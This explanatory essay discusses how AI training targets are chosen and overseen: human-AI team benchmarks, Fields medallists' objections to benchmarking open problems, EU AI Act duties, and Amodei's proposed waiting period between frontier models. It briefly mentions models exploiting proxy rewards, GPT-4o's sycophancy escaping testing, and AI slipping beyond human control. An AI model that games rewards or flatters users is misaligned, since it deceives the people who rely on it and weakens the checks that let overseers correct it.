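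Scoring two models on how well they work with a person, instead of alone, can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A finds the right total in 70% of ledgers. Its mistakes look convincing, so an accountant who checks its work corrects only 10% of them, and the team gets 73% right. Model B is right only 60% of the time, but it marks the payments it is unsure about, so the accountant corrects 60% of its mistakes and the team gets 84% right. A developer who looked only at solo scores would choose model A.

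The position paper cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a model more accurate on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong. It also cites research by Schmutz and colleagues, in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust.

An obvious objection is cost, which the position paper proposes to limit by using cheap solo tests first, then simulated people, and real participants only for systems close to release. That could work for evaluation, but in training, a simulated accountant would be another proxy reward for the model to exploit.

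Including a person also stops raising the team's score once the model is good enough. Suppose a later model is right 98% of the time, and the accountant corrects a fifth of its mistakes but wrongly changes 3% of its correct answers. The team is then right about 95.5% of the time, so the model would score higher alone. A developer could add points for what the accountant learns, or for keeping a person in control, but the developer would have to decide that those things matter, because the test doesn't show it.

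It's also unclear how much effect the tests have. An employer that wants to cut its wage bill will pay for a model that replaces people, whatever the benchmarks measure. Better team tests would probably change what researchers work on more than what customers buy. They still seem worth having where people and AI systems will work together, because a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to how well it will work with people.

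### The mathematicians' objection

Mathematicians have made the most prominent complaint about AI companies' choice of targets. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and more than 7,200 people did within five days.

The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, they regard solving problems as both a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. If companies race to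 produce answers, that slower work may not happen.

This is the same worry as over-optimization, with solved problems as the proxy for understanding. A program can check a proof, but it can't check whether mathematicians have understood it.

The declaration also describes more immediate harms. Companies have rushed out announcements without taking time to credit earlier work, and students risk losing problems they need for practice. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt a large AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, 정 (2026) reports from South Korea that the medallists expect other fields to face similar conflicts.

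Many mathematicians had raised related concerns in June in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that companies' publicity gives a distorted picture of the discipline.

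In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. Finding a ship's longitude was once a celebrated problem, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, but the point about theorems is correct. It doesn't answer the worry about students, though, since someone has to learn enough mathematics to tell which machine-made results are worth understanding.

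M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but finds the declaration naive. He argues that companies were always going to have commercial goals, and that it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing results when universities and journals have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. His criticism is a useful warning to anyone who wants people to keep authority over training, because people can choose bad targets too.

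The medallists have a good case for being consulted, since they know what the problems were for and their field bears much of the harm. Their case for a veto is weaker, because nobody owns an open problem and an engineer who needs a theorem may not care how many mathematicians understand its proof. Some of their complaints would be easy to address. A company could still solve a problem, then spend a few months writing up the proof properly and crediting earlier work before announcing it. For now, companies can ignore such requests, because no law gives mathematicians a role in choosing what a model trains on.

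### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty to keep people in charge of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A recruiter, for example, must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its ranking and stop it. The duty affects how developers design a system, but the oversight it calls for takes place during use. It doesn't require a person to write or approve the tasks and scores that taught the system what a good applicant looks like. (These rules had an original start date of August 2026, which the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone.)

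Other parts of the Act do regulate training. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods and what the model is designed to optimize for, and regulators can ask to see this documentation. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A regulator could learn from the documentation that a developer had trained a model to reject insurance claims, but the duty to document doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in that aim.

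Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, would rather rely on product liability than have officials approve models. On December 9, 2026, the EU is introducing strict product liability rules that let people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. These rules give developers a reason to avoid injuries, but they apply only after the harm has happened. They also exclude purely financial losses, so a patient who lost money because a model wrongly rejected a claim couldn't use them.

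California requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the United States has no comparable federal law. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on September 29. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for a slowdown.

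### A wait before the next model

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, on the grounds that authoritarian states might then get there first and that the benefits are large. The law would instead slow the leading companies down at certain points. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarizes its main requirements:

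- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.
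- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build the next one.

Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model starts improving its successor. Otherwise, people may not find the new model's faults until it has influenced the next one. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

The effect of a wait depends on how long it takes to build a model. This table shows how many successive models a developer could build in a year if each one needed the help of the one before:

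| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

When building a model takes 120 days, a 14-day wait makes little difference. A wait is mainly meant to limit how often new models can be built if AI makes development much faster. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four a year.

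In practice the limit would be looser, because people and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait. A developer might also release a series of small improvements, each too small to trigger the rule. The wait is useful only if people spend it looking for problems, and they may learn very little if the model sits unused for 90 days. OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update during testing, but it became obvious within two days of the full release.

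Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and competitors. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay like this sets a company back against its competitors. This also suggests why he wants a law. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, whereas a rule for all American companies would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. Chinese developers would still gain time unless they accepted a similar rule.

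Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, which addresses much of the complaint about small models. But a start-up about to catch up with the leaders would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Some safety advocates worry instead that exempting small models would leave some dangerous ones unregulated.

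Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in that position has less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals do. The November plan partly meets this objection, because it would let a government block training without the company's agreement.

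In a proposal published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

Both proposals would make it easier to slow or stop training, but companies would still decide what to train models to do. For example, a developer could pass every safety test, wait the 90 days, and still release a model that is extremely good at rejecting insurance claims.
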